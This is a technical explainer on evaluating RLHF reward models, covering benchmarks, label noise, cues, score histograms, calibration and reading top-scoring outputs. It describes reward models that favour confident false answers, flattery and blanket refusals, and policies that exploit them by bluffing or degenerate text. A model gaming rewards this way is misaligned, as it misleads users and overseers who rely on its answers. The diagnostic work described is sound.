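The same reward model will have considerably lower accuracy when it must pick the good response out of four instead of two. If the scores of good and bad responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, a model that gets 90% of pairs right will rank the good response first of four about 78% of the time. Under the same assumption, 40% on a four-way test corresponds to about 64% on pairs, which is weak but better than guessing, even though 40% on pairs would be worse.

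The sixth subset, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the score gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six subsets, so the 160 prompts that test precise instructions count as much as the 495 that test whether an answer is on topic.

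### Benchmark scores in 2026

The best overall score on RewardBench 2 in mid-2025 was 77.2%, from a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge. A year later, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 84.1%. This is a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, so a high score doesn't require a very large model.

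Scalar reward models still do poorly at judging whether a response follows precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter. In 2025 the leading models on RewardBench 2 scored between about 33% and 55% on the subset that tests this. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 64.1% for a Skywork reward model and 81.9% for its own method, which learns explicit criteria for a language model to apply. On the benchmark's safety subset, the Skywork model scores higher, at 96.7% compared with 72.4% for the rubrics. A team should check the subsets closest to its own use before the average.

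RM-Bench, another curated benchmark, varies the style of the responses. On its easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and on its hard ones the wrong response does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for a range of models (the average also covers a middle level of difficulty):

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 42.1 |
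| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 97.6 | 93.5 |

The 27-billion-parameter model does worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, so style often outweighs correctness in its scores. The newest model scores only four points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. A reward model trained in 2026 that scores 70% on RM-Bench is therefore well below what is possible, although 70% would be a good result on InstructGPT's labels.

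Published scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 and sets aside 100 cases from each of the other five subsets to develop its method. Leaving out Ties can change how models rank. In Malik and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.8 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash across all six subsets but would be 1.1 points ahead across the five without Ties.

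### Reading a low score

Low accuracy can come from noisy labels in the held-out set, too little training data, or a fault in the model or code.

Noise in the held-out labels lowers measured accuracy even when the model is good. If a model picks the better response with probability a, and a share e of the held-out labels are wrong at random, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A reward model that is right 90% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 74% if a fifth of the labels are wrong. To check for label errors, a second person can label a sample of the held-out comparisons to see how often the two labels agree. Two hundred comparisons are enough to tell 60% agreement from 80%.

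Random noise in the training labels does less damage. If people prefer a response with probability p, flipping a share e of the labels changes that probability to p(1 − 2e) + e. As long as e is below a half, the response that most people prefer will still get most of the labels, so a model with enough data will learn the same order with smaller margins. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested this by swapping chosen and rejected responses in several training sets, and found that up to a point the swaps did not hurt the reward models' performance. But if annotators systematically prefer confident wrong answers, the model will learn to score those answers higher, and its held-out accuracy will still look fine.

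If the labels agree well but accuracy is still low, the next thing to check is whether there is enough data. You can test this by training the reward model on a quarter, a half and all of the comparisons and plotting the held-out accuracy. If accuracy is still rising when you use all of them, more comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues' smallest datasets produced reward models that barely beat chance, so a lack of data alone can explain low accuracy.

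If the curve is flat and well below the agreement rate, a fault is more likely. Scoring the same held-out comparisons with a strong public reward model, using the same code, can help locate it. If the public model does much better, the problem is probably in the new model's training. If both do badly, the problem may be in the labels or the shared code, and the quick tests from the previous section can help show which.

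### Reading a score above the ceiling

A score far above the ceiling is also a warning. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on its data as suspect, with leaked validation data or misaligned labels as the likely cause. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* applies a fixed rule when a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the confidence interval. It attributes the result to a ceiling that was too low, leaked test labels, or different measurement conditions for the classifier and the ceiling, rather than to superhuman performance.

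The ceiling is worth rechecking first because it is easy to set too low. People often use the agreement rate, which is only the bottom of the range. The agreement study may also have used harder comparisons or different people than the held-out set. In the InstructGPT study, a second group of labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the main group. Using the second group's rate raises the top of the range from 84% to 87%. If a language model produced the held-out labels, the human agreement rate is the wrong basis for the ceiling, because a model's choices may be much more consistent than a group of people's.

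If the ceiling estimate is correct, the remaining possible explanations for accuracy above it are leakage between the training and held-out sets and cues that give the label away. A cue is a surface feature, such as length, that predicts which response is the chosen one. In data where people simply picked the response they liked, a cue can't raise accuracy above the ceiling, because p already reflects any preference for features such as length. Cues become a problem when the way the comparisons were built determines the label. Suppose a developer adds comparisons in which a strong model wrote every chosen response and a weak model every rejected one. A reward model can get all of these right by recognising the strong model's style, even if people would disagree about which responses are better.

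### Baselines that expose cues

Simple baselines show how much of a score cues could explain. None of them needs new labels.

- **Pick the longer response.** Also try picking the shorter one, because the cue can run either way.
- **Score without the prompt.** Delete the prompt and run the reward model on the responses alone. A small classifier trained only on responses is a stronger test, since it can find cues that this particular reward model ignores.
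- **Guess which model wrote it.** Use the training comparisons to rank the models that wrote the responses by how often they win. On each held-out comparison, pick the response from the higher-ranked author.

A scorer can legitimately beat chance without seeing the prompt, because a garbled or rude response is usually worse whatever the prompt. Testing a scorer this way is most informative on examples where the prompt is needed to tell which response is better. In the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, most of the rejected responses are sensible answers to a slightly different prompt. A scorer that never sees the prompt should do little better there than the 25% expected by chance, and a much higher score suggests that cues in the responses give away the right choice.

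A reward model could get nearly all the comparisons right in three parts of RewardBench just by recognising the source of each response. In one chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote the rejected ones. In another, Llama 2 Chat 70B wrote the chosen responses and Guanaco 13B wrote the rejected ones. For mathematics, the chosen answers are reference solutions and the rejected ones come from a language model. In a third chat subset, Tülu 2 DPO 70B wrote the chosen responses and was also ranked on the leaderboard as a reward model. It may have had an advantage on its own writing, although Starling did almost as well on chat without that advantage.

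Lambert and colleagues selected pairs in which the chosen response is about as long as the rejected one or shorter, so a model can't score well just by favouring long answers. More than ten models still scored above 90% on a chat subset in which the chosen and rejected responses had the same average length. However, if chosen responses are often shorter, this selection gives an advantage to models that favour short answers.

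### UNMASK and the cues in RewardBench 2

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. The program then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, corrects for the large number of tests, and keeps only those whose association also holds in a second part of the data.

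On RewardBench 2, this revealed cues in five of the six subsets. The table's odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Precision is the share of responses with the cue that have the label.

| Subset | Cue in the response | Predicts | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic language ("sorry") | Chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 |
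| Safety | "Cannot", "can't" or "unable" | Chosen | 10.2 | 0.67 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 0.82 |
| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 0.92 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 0.84 |

None of the 95 patterns proposed for precise instructions passed the tests. The correct response to such an instruction is the one that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter, so a general cue is of little help in identifying it.

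Precision depends on how common each label is. In most of the subsets, three in four responses are rejected, so a cue with no value would have a precision of 0.75 for "rejected" and 0.25 for "chosen". The 0.82 for long responses in Focus is therefore only a modest improvement. A precision of 0.47 for "chosen" is a larger improvement, since it is nearly double the baseline.

A better measure of a cue is the score a reward model could get by using it alone. The odds ratio and precision for length in Focus imply that about 90% of rejected responses and 60% of chosen ones exceed 300 words. Suppose a scorer picks at random among the responses of 300 words or fewer, or among all four if none is that short. If the four lengths are independent, it will be right about 46% of the time. The same calculation for "cannot", "can't" or "unable" in Safety gives about 51%. Both are roughly twice the 25% expected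 from guessing, but leading reward models score about 90% or more on these subsets, so neither cue explains most of their success.

The refusal cues in Safety arise because Malik and colleagues pair one response that rightly declines with three that comply. A reward model that favoured every refusal would score well, even if it also preferred refusals to harmless requests. The first RewardBench tested both cases where the model should refuse and cases where it should answer. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat got 87.0% of comparisons right in the former but only 16.8% in the latter. Anyone who relies on the safety score of RewardBench 2 also needs a set of harmless prompts on which the helpful answer is the chosen one.

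Ravuru and Srivastava looked for cues in the data but did not test whether any reward model uses them. They did test two classifiers on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The cue with the highest odds ratio had no clear effect on either classifier, though they had only 27 usable examples for that cue.

Comparisons where a cue points to the wrong response show whether the reward model itself relies on that cue. Lambert and colleagues report that Starling-RM-34B got 91.0% right on ordinary comparisons from LLMBar, a test of instruction-following. It got 31.3% right on 134 adversarial ones, where the rejected response looks good but answers a similar prompt instead of the one given.

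## What does the overlap between chosen and rejected scores show?

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10. To see the margins, people usually plot the chosen and rejected scores as two histograms on one axis. Heavy overlap often doesn't indicate a bad reward model, because the plot mixes responses to different prompts.

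### Drawing and measuring the overlap

The plot has two histograms with the same bins, one for the scores of all chosen responses in the held-out set and one for the scores of all rejected responses. Each bar shows the share of that histogram's scores that fall in the bin, so each histogram adds up to 1. The overlap coefficient is the sum, over all bins, of the smaller of the two shares.

With few scores per bin, chance differences make the histograms look more separate than the underlying distributions are. Two samples of 985 scores from the same distribution have an expected overlap of only about 0.90 if they fill 30 bins evenly, and two samples of 200 have about 0.78. You can estimate this baseline for a real test set by swapping the chosen and rejected scores in each comparison with 50% probability, then measuring the overlap again.

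The standardised gap avoids bins altogether:

d = (mean chosen score − mean rejected score) / s, where s = √((s_chosen² + s_rejected²)/2)

Here s_chosen and s_rejected are the two standard deviations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their curves cross halfway between the means. The shared area consists of two tails, one on each side of that point, each with area Φ(−d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The overlap coefficient is therefore 2Φ(−d/2).

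A third measure, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, measures how well cut-off scores separate chosen from rejected responses. For each possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of chosen responses above it against the share of rejected responses above it. The area equals the chance that a random chosen response outscores a random rejected one, possibly from a different prompt, with ties counting as half. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the area is Φ(d/√2).

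### Why a good reward model can have overlapping histograms

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses 10 and 9 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Its accuracy is 100%, but the chosen and rejected scores interleave. If we compare each chosen response with each rejected one regardless of prompt, the chosen response wins three times out of four, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.75. With 100 prompts spaced in the same way, the area falls to 0.505, while accuracy stays at 100%.

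Training doesn't constrain these baselines, and in real reward models they vary a lot between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, the share was 34–64% for the reward models and about zero for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45–65% for the reward models and 26% for the human ratings. Much of the width of a pooled histogram can therefore come from differences between prompts.

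The effect on accuracy depends on ρ, the correlation between the chosen and rejected scores for the same prompt. If the scores are jointly normal with a common standard deviation s, the margin has standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)), so:

accuracy = Φ(d / √(2(1 − ρ)))

When ρ is zero, this is the same as the area under the curve. The more the two scores share a baseline, the further accuracy rises above the area:

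| d | Overlap coefficient | Area under the curve | Accuracy if ρ = 0.5 | Accuracy if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The pooled measures are the right ones when someone will compare scores across prompts, for example to filter a dataset by keeping the 30% of responses with the highest scores. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that six reward models used this way selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's baseline from the scores lowered those averages by 0.07 to 0.33, so the baselines contained some information about quality.

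A fixed safety threshold also depends on absolute scores. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta added a term to the loss of its safety reward model to separate safe from unsafe responses. The share of unsafe responses scoring below the threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so differences in baseline scores between prompts don't affect them.

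### Two reward models on UltraFeedback

The RewardBench reproducibility study by Interconnects gives means and standard deviations for the models it tested on 985 UltraFeedback comparisons. The table uses the runs with a batch size of 1. Accuracy is measured, but the last four rows are normal approximations calculated from the other figures.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
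| Mean chosen score | 4.25 | 1.05 | 3.61 |
| Mean rejected score | 1.60 | 0.22 | 3.77 |
| Standard deviations (chosen, rejected) | 3.21, 3.06 | 3.30, 2.90 | 3.54, 3.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Standardised gap d | 0.84 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Area under the curve | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Correlation ρ implied by the accuracy | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

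The stronger model's histograms of chosen and rejected scores share two-thirds of their area, yet the model ranks 76% of the comparisons correctly, a respectable result that would be hard to guess from the plot. The weaker model's scores are about as spread out, but its mean chosen and rejected scores are only a third as far apart as the stronger model's.

The cost model, which scores harmfulness, has almost identical histograms for chosen and rejected responses. Its implied correlation of 0.93 suggests its score depends mainly on the prompt. This makes sense if most of the prompts are harmless and any reasonable answer to them is harmless too.

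The study's developers also added the mean margin to their software's output. They hypothesized that models with wider margins would be less sensitive to numerical noise, but there is little support for this in the results for these two models. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 20 changed the net number of correct comparisons by 11 for the stronger model and 10 for the weaker one. Noise can reverse only margins close to zero, and the two models have similar shares of these. Under the normal approximation, 1.7% of the stronger model's margins and 2.1% of the weaker model's are within 0.1 of zero.

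### The histogram of margins

A single histogram of the margins, meaning the chosen score minus the rejected score for each pair, is more direct than comparing the two score distributions. The subtraction cancels the prompt's baseline, and accuracy is the share of the histogram above zero. If most of the errors lie just under zero, the model is getting close comparisons wrong. A long tail to the left means that its scores strongly contradict some of the labels.

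Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, published margin histograms for two reward models, one trained on Chinese comparisons and one on English. The Chinese model agreed with people more often, which they attributed to clearer differences between the responses in the Chinese data. They then read the comparisons where the models and people disagreed most. In the Chinese data, the reward model gave higher scores to longer answers that contained made-up facts. In the English data, it scored answers that admitted a lack of information below ones that sounded helpful but were false.

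Anthropic had found the same kind of error a year earlier. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) shows a histogram of a 52-billion-parameter reward model's predictions on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Three outliers stand out on the histogram, though they barely affect accuracy. In each, the model scored the worse response well above the better one. The better responses admit ignorance, while the worse ones are polished and misleading. A policy trained against a reward model like this could learn to bluff.

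A negative margin can also mean that the label is wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH data, each with the comparisons in a different order, and averaged their margins on each comparison. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training comparisons, even though the models had trained on those labels.

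To check the human labels, they had GPT-4 label the validation comparisons and sorted these by average margin. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest margins, 54.4% of a group near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Many of the most negative margins therefore probably come from labelling errors. But GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models, such as a bias towards confident answers, so a person should read a sample before anyone flips the labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) similarly uses margins from an independent reward model to flag possibly mislabelled pairs in public preference datasets.

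### What different shapes suggest

The table lists common shapes, in either kind of histogram, with their likely causes and a next test.

| Shape | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected scores overlap almost completely | Different prompt baselines, very close comparisons, or a model that has learned little | Plot the margins. If they centre on zero too, run the tests for faulty code and score the same comparisons with a strong public model |
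| Two humps | Two kinds of prompt, two sources of responses, or a loss that pushes scores apart | Plot each category and source separately |
| Long tail | Confident mistakes, wrong labels, unusual inputs, or a batching fault | Read the 50 most extreme cases and rescore them one at a time |
| Spike at one value | Rounding, few score levels, a cap on scores, or truncated or empty inputs | Count the distinct scores and read the inputs behind the spike |
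| Very wide separation | Easy comparisons, cues that give the label away, or a good model | Run the cue baselines and try closer comparisons |

Wang and colleagues plot the scores of their best reward model checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on the HH dataset. The chosen and rejected scores overlap heavily, which they interpret as a failure to tell the two kinds of response apart. The plot alone can't show that, because it pools scores from different prompts. HH is also noisy, so even an excellent reward model would have many small or negative margins on it.

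The same paper describes "reward inflation", in which chosen and rejected scores rose together as training continued while the gap between them stayed about the same. A rising average score during reward-model training therefore does not indicate progress.

Lambert and colleagues plot the scores of many public reward models on RewardBench. Few of the distributions are both bell-shaped and centred on zero. Starling and UltraRM, two of the better models, have larger gaps between the chosen and rejected means than most. Wide gaps are easier to achieve on RewardBench's clear-cut pairs, and they can hide a weakness such as UltraRM's on safety. When chat models serve as reward models, their scores are all large negative numbers, because each is a sum of log-probabilities over the whole response. These large negative values are harmless because only the differences between scores matter.

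The two-hump shape appears in *Llama 2*. Meta's annotators recorded how much better the chosen response was, and the developers used these ratings to set a margin m for each comparison. As Lambert explains, the loss becomes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m). In the stronger version, m was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for the closest comparisons. When m is 3, a score difference of 3 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of the 0.05 it would give without the margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

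Adding the margin m to the loss split the scores into two groups, more sharply when m was larger. Average accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without m, 63.0% with small values and 62.9% with large ones. Someone judging only by the histograms would have thought the model trained with m was much better. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because it brought little benefit at larger scale.

The plot can also have two humps because the test set mixes two kinds of prompt. Anthropic's reward model gave differently distributed scores for ordinary requests for help and for attempts to provoke harmful answers. A plot that combined them could show two humps even if the model did poorly at separating good answers from bad ones within each kind.

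Rounding can give different responses exactly the same score, which is easy to overlook. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), a Skywork reward model scored five responses to each of 3,854 prompts. In 11.5% of these sets, at least two responses had the same score, which the paper attributes to the bf16 number format. The median score was 14.56, and bf16 numbers near that value are 1/16 apart, widening to 1/8 above 16. Each set contains ten pairs, so roughly 1.2% of pairs are tied, and counting ties as correct or incorrect can change accuracy by about one percentage point.

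Wide separation on one dataset doesn't guarantee good results on another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. The models' accuracy depended on both the size of the margins and how well the training comparisons connected to the responses in the test.

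### Coarse scores from judges and rubrics

When a language model rates responses from 1 to 5, the score distribution has five spikes. The overlap coefficient still works if each score has its own bin. Suppose 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of the chosen responses receive scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, compared with 15%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the rejected ones. Adding the smaller share at each score gives an overlap of 0.65. A random chosen response outscores a random rejected one 60% of the time and ties with it 20% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.70. Formulas for normal distributions fit such scores poorly, so both measures are better calculated directly from the counts.

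Averaging a judge's ratings gives finer scores than using a single rating. For open models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. They couldn't use this method with two closed models, so they sampled ten ratings per response and took the mean. Both methods break many ties, but some of the new differences from sampling will be noise.

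*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models with continuous scores are oversensitive, because they rank responses that are equally good. A policy trained against an oversensitive reward model learns from score differences that have nothing to do with quality. The paper proposes measuring how well a reward model identifies equally good responses, which it calls specificity, separately from how well it tells good responses from bad ones. Ordinary accuracy tests only the second ability.

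The margin histogram can show this if the test set includes pairs of equally good responses, such as two correct answers to the same question. Their margins should be close to zero. If they spread as widely as the margins between good and bad responses, a coarser score may be a safer reward, because it turns small differences into ties.

### Calibration: do the margins match the win rates?

The Bradley–Terry model turns each margin into a predicted win rate, such as 73% for a margin of 1. A reward model is calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring response at the predicted rates.

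We can check whether a reward model's score margins accurately predict annotators' choices by grouping held-out comparisons by margin size. In each group, the average of σ(margin size) is the predicted share of comparisons in which annotators chose the higher-scoring response. If the actual share is lower, the reward model is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the result in one number. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines it as the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each group. For example, suppose 600 comparisons have an average prediction of 95% and a win rate of 80%, and the other 400 have 60% for both. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

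The same paper warns that a model can get a perfect ECE by always predicting the average. For example, a reward model that gives every response the same score predicts a 50% chance of winning for every comparison. If the test includes each comparison in both orders, as in *RewardUQ* (2026), exactly half the outcomes are wins, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, doesn't have this flaw. This model would get a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better.

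Anthropic's 2022 paper plots accuracy against the margin between the chosen and rejected scores. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. Calibration is worth checking separately on those comparisons because policy optimisation will push responses into that range.

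We can estimate the calibration of the two UltraFeedback models, again using a normal approximation. If the margins are normal with mean μ and variance v, the density at +m is e^(2μm/v) times the density at −m. The higher-scoring response should then win with probability σ(2μm/v). The model predicts σ(m), so it is calibrated only if v = 2μ. The stronger model has 2μ = 5.3, and its accuracy implies that v is about 13.5, so its margins are about 2.5 times too large for these labels. At a margin of 2, both models predict that the higher-scoring response will win 88% of the time, but we should expect about 69% for the stronger model and only 56% for the weaker one.

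Overconfidence like this is common. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) explains that widely spread scores push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. If scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, about 12% of pairs get a predicted probability above 90% or below 10%. With a standard deviation of 3, about 60% do. Wang and colleagues found that most predictions were close to 0 or 1 after 10,000 training steps on HH. Those predictions are too confident, because people agree only 63% of the time on that data.

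Miscalibration is simple to correct, because dividing every score by the same number changes the predicted probabilities without changing any ranking. *WildReward* (2026) fits σ(a × margin + b) to half of the test comparisons, a method known as Platt scaling, and measures the ECE on the other half. The constant b should be zero if the data include each comparison in both orders, because swapping the responses must turn a prediction of 70% into 30%.

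*WildReward* reports an ECE of 2.8% after this adjustment. An earlier study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), found 14.5% for a reward model with 72.3% accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 5.2% for a model that assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, but it groups the scores into bad, normal and good before calculating the ECE. The three figures measure different things, so ranking the models by them would mean little.

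### Why the scale of the scores matters

Multiplying every score by a positive constant c leaves accuracy, d, the overlap coefficient and the area under the curve unchanged. It can still change the trained policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β. Each response's probability is proportional to:

(probability under the reference) × e^(reward/β)

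Reward and β appear in this formula only as the ratio reward/β, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Suppose response A scores 1 point higher than response B and β is 0.5. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e² ≈ 7.4. If all the scores double, the factor becomes e⁴ ≈ 55. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies at the same β. A team that replaces its reward model should compare the spread of the old and new scores within prompts before reusing the old β.

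Some training methods remove the reward's scale. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of PPO that subtracts the batch's average reward, divides by its standard deviation and caps the result at ±δ. The division cancels c, and the cap limits the influence of a long tail. With a cap of 0.3, training was more stable at first, but the trends suggested that the policy would still collapse into repetitive patterns with longer training.

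Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses to a prompt, so c cancels there as well. But if the responses are equally good and their scores differ by only 0.01, the division makes these differences as large as those between good and bad answers, and the policy trains on noise. The problem doesn't arise if the scores are coarse enough that these responses get identical rewards, because there are then no differences to enlarge.

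## How should the highest-scoring outputs be read?

Most responses in a held-out test set are ordinary and fall in the middle of the score histogram. Policy optimisation pushes the language model towards outputs with very high scores, where the test set has few examples. Reading the highest-scoring outputs is a way to check the reward model in that range.

### Why the top needs its own check

If the held-out responses come from the starting policy, before any optimisation, about one in 64 is in the top 64th for its prompt. A test set of 1,000 comparisons has 2,000 responses, so about 31 are in this top group. But both responses are in it in only one comparison in 64² = 4,096, so the test set probably has no such comparison. Accuracy on the test set is therefore almost no evidence of how well the reward model ranks two very high-scoring responses against each other.

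Best-of-64 sampling produces high-scoring responses directly. Half of its outputs outscore at least 98.9% of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats.

The top is also where the reward model's mistakes collect, because picking the highest scores favours overrated responses as well as good ones.

### Drawing and ranking the responses

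A reading can go like this:

1. Choose at least 60 prompts from the set the policy will train on, including some from every category.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy, with the same sampling settings as in training, and score them all.
3. For each prompt, keep the response with the highest score, the one with the lowest, and one drawn at random from the rest.
4. Shuffle the three and hide their scores. A reader ranks them by quality and notes anything unusual.
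5. Reveal the scores. For every feature in the notes, count how many top responses have it and how many random ones do.
6. Collect the prompts where the reader ranked the top response below the random one, and read those responses again closely.

This takes 3,840 responses, fewer than Nemotron 3 Nano's training generated in two steps.

The random responses give a base rate. If 40 of the 60 top responses open with a compliment, that looks like a spurious preference, unless 38 of the random ones do too. The bottom responses show what the reward model penalises, and finding an honest "I don't know" among them is as worrying as finding a bluff among the top responses.

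Step 6 is included because some faults don't recur. A reward model might overrate a wrong proof on one prompt and an invented quotation on another. The two responses share no wording, so counting features would miss both.

The reader has to rank outputs within each prompt, because the top of a pooled list comes mostly from prompts with high baselines. Suppose differences between prompts make up half the variance in scores, which is within the range measured on HelpSteer2, and that both the baselines and the variation around them are normally distributed. A response in the top 1% of the pooled scores then comes, on average, from a prompt whose baseline is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, higher than 97% of prompts. The reader would keep seeing the same few kinds of prompt and might conclude that the reward model scores recipes higher than tax advice, which doesn't matter for best-of-n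 sampling or GRPO.

If there isn't time to read every prompt, a sensible place to start is where the top score is furthest above the prompt's median.

### How many to read

If a share f of the top outputs has some feature, the chance of seeing it at least once in m outputs is 1 − (1 − f)^m. For a feature in 5% of them, reading 60 gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60). The same chance requires reading 14 outputs for a feature in 20% of them and 299 for a feature in 1%.

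A reader may see a feature once without noticing it. If a reader has to see a feature three times before it registers, reading 60 outputs gives only a 58% chance of catching one present in 5% of outputs, and a 95% chance requires about 125. Sixty is therefore a minimum, enough for obvious faults, and for subtler ones if the reader writes down every oddity the first time it appears.

### What readers have found

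The best-known examples come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. The researchers trained several policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

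The paper prints eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", a run of three question marks, a swear word and the word "pls". Six say that someone is doing something "stubbornly", including a man whose own summary says only that he would like to learn gymnastics. The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

Anyone who read two or three of these summaries would see that something was wrong. But reading the best of 64 samples would not have found them, because best-of-64 sampling reaches a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats, and these summaries appeared at 250. Reaching 250 nats with best-of-n sampling would take about 10^109 samples per prompt. The summaries show where optimisation can end up, and the early signs are usually much harder to notice.

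OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fainter pattern. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Investigators compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. GPT-5.5, which had started training before they found the cause, showed the same pattern.

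A single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, so a reader could easily miss it. A short program can supplement the reading by comparing how often each word appears in the top few responses to each prompt and in the rest, using all 3,840 samples instead of the 180 that someone reads.

### Looking inside the reward model

Another way to find features is to search the reward model's internal states. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to do this on a 7-billion-parameter reward model for Anthropic's HH data. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express another network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as repeated text.

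The researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of the model, with about 32,000 features per layer, and selected the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences. They used a fast approximation to estimate how much each feature affected the score, then removed the 300 most important features one at a time to measure the actual effect.

Repeated text, web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the score, while thanks and "You're right" raised it. For a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored lower than a "yo mama" joke. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer raised its score.

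Removing the features usually explained only part of a score difference. Some features appeared to respond to film titles and famous names, but the researchers couldn't use them to change the score of new examples. The test conversations were short and artificial, so the reward model may behave more sensibly on text like its training data.

A commenter asked whether the method works better than reading the reward model's highest-scoring outputs and editing examples to test a hunch. The reply was that features help isolate an effect, because someone who shortens a response may also remove punctuation that affects the score. But the study did not compare the two approaches. Another commenter searched the HH training data for web addresses and found 940 comparisons where only the rejected response had one, and 199 where only the chosen response did. This imbalance probably explains why the reward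 model penalizes web addresses.

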